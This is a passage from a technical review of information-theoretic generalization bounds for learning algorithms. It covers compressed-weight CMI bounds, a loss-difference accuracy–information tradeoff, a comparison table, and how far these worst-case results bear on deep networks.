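Sefidgaran and colleagues instead measure the information in a compressed version of the trained weights, leaving training unchanged. They multiply the weights by a random matrix to reduce them to a few numbers, add noise to these or round them, and map the result back to the original space. The bound contains the CMI of the compressed weights plus the amount by which the original weights' generalization gap exceeds that of the compressed weights.

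For the problem of Attias and co-workers, this limits the gap to $8LR/\sqrt n$ for every learner, dimension and data distribution. Projecting to a single number is enough, because a suitable random projection preserves inner products on average. A compressed version of the weights can therefore have a useful CMI bound even when the weights themselves have high CMI. For this problem, though, the bound is weaker than the $LR/\sqrt n$ given by the direct argument above. For some non-convex losses that also depend on the weights only through an inner product, the projection method gives a rate of $n^{-1/4}$.

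They apply the same device to memorization. Every learner on this problem has a compressed version with nearly the same expected gap, and no adversary can reliably trace that version's training data. They conclude that memorization is not necessary for good generalization. If "generalization" means a small gap, this is true but easy to show, since a learner that ignores its data has no gap and memorizes nothing. They also give a version for the population loss, which is more relevant.

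This result does not contradict the theorem about accurate learners, because the compressed weights leave the ball of radius $R$. Their squared length grows at least like $n^3$ when the dimension grows as fast as the theorem of Attias and co-workers requires. The large random errors from compression cancel on average with a linear loss, but they generally would not with a curved one.

### Accuracy also forces information into the losses

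The lower bounds above for arbitrary learners all concern the weights. By the data-processing inequality, predictions and losses can contain much less information, which is why the CMI bounds for deep networks use them. Yueksel (2026) proves in *An Accuracy–Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information* that on some problems even the difference between the two losses in a pair must reveal the coin.

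The theorem covers linear predictors whose weights stay in the unit ball, with a smooth convex loss that has a non-zero slope at zero, such as the logistic loss, and a suitable regularizer or none. The examples have independent coordinates $\pm1/\sqrt d$, with $d$ at least about $32n$. Consider any learner that has excess loss at most $\varepsilon$ on every such distribution and uses no more examples than it needs, up to a constant factor. On some distribution, its loss differences contain a number of bits proportional to $n$. If an observer sees them only through Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\tau$, the worst case is of order

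$$\frac{n}{1+(\tau/\varepsilon)^2}\text{ bits}.$$

Noise much larger than the excess loss masks most of the information. Every learner with weights in the ball has a generalization gap of at most $4L/\sqrt n$, but a loss-difference bound scaled by the range of the loss cannot go to zero on all these distributions.

The proof shows that an accurate learner's loss is lower on training examples than on fresh ones by about $\varepsilon$, on average over a suitable collection of distributions. It then shows that the loss differences are also of order $\varepsilon$, so random variation does not hide this systematic difference. The constants are weak. For the linear loss with a quadratic regularizer, the theorem guarantees only about 0.0004 bits per pair, while Yueksel measured about 0.9 bits in simulations with $d=64n$ and between 50 and 3,000 examples.

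The table compares bounds for a learner that returns the average of 1,000 examples in 64,000 dimensions, with $L=R=1$. The measured values average over distributions with means near zero. (The regularizer cancels out of the gap, so the stability bounds use only the linear part of the loss.)

| Quantity | Value | Uses information? |
|---|---|---|
| True gap | 0.001 | – |
| Loss-difference CMI, scaled by the range | at least 2.1 | yes |
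| Random projection and quantization | 0.25 | yes |
| $LR/\sqrt n$ | 0.032 | no |
| Stability times information | at most 0.0024 | yes |
| Stability alone | 0.002 | no |
| Root mean square of the loss differences | 0.0011 | no |

Yueksel also shows that multiplying the information by the root mean square of the loss differences, instead of their range, restores the right order of magnitude. But the average of a set of numbers never exceeds their root mean square, so the root mean square alone is already a bound, and the information term adds nothing useful on this problem.

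Yueksel's conditions indicate where to expect such failures. If the slope at zero vanishes, the learner can always return zero and reveal nothing about the data. If the dimension is well below $n/\log n$, rounding the weights gives an accurate learner whose losses contain far fewer than $n$ bits. Accuracy on a single distribution does not require the learner to reveal anything either, since it could return the best weights for that distribution without looking at the data.

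### Do these worst cases resemble deep learning?

None of these theorems implies that a network trained on photographs must reveal a lot about its training data. Each one requires the learner to be accurate on a whole family of distributions, then shows that it must reveal a lot on at least one of them. CIFAR-10 comes from a single distribution, and nothing suggests that it is one of these unfavourable cases. For example, neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated, whereas the lower bounds of Livni, Attias and co-workers, and Yueksel all use distributions with independent coordinates.

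The dimensions differ too. At 50,000 examples, the first construction of Haghifam and colleagues needs more than $2^{50{,}000}$ weights, and the one with random directions needs 5 billion. Yueksel's condition requires only about 1.6 million dimensions, and many networks have more weights than that. But Yueksel's theorem is about linear predictors, and the closest match in a deep network is the last layer, trained on fixed features. In ResNet-50, that layer receives only 2,048 numbers per image.

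Yueksel's kind of failure is a concern for cross-entropy, but much less for classification error. In the example with the average of 1,000 vectors, a loss difference of about 0.001 is enough to recognize training data. With an error rate, every loss difference is $-1$, 0 or 1, so differences that small cannot occur. Wang and Mao showed earlier that for a network with zero training error, the loss differences alone contain on average exactly as many bits per pair as the population error rate. For continuous losses between 0 and 1, the random bits that Dong and colleagues substitute for losses also avoid the failure, and Yueksel's theorem does not cover their formula.

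The results are more worrying for bounds based on the weights. Haghifam and colleagues say their theorem casts doubt on analysing SGD by adding equal Gaussian noise to every weight, as several bounds for deep networks do. Their example shows how this can fail even on a convex problem. A few weights store recognizable traces of the data, and the noise needed to hide those traces accumulates over all the other weights. Whether trained networks behave this way is an empirical question. Noise shaped to the flat directions of the loss may do better, but the convex results don't guarantee it.

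Memorization also occurs outside convex problems. Brown et al. showed in 2021 that for some natural prediction tasks, accurate learners must encode much of their training data in the model. A large $I(S;W)$ is therefore compatible with good generalization and is not evidence of overfitting.
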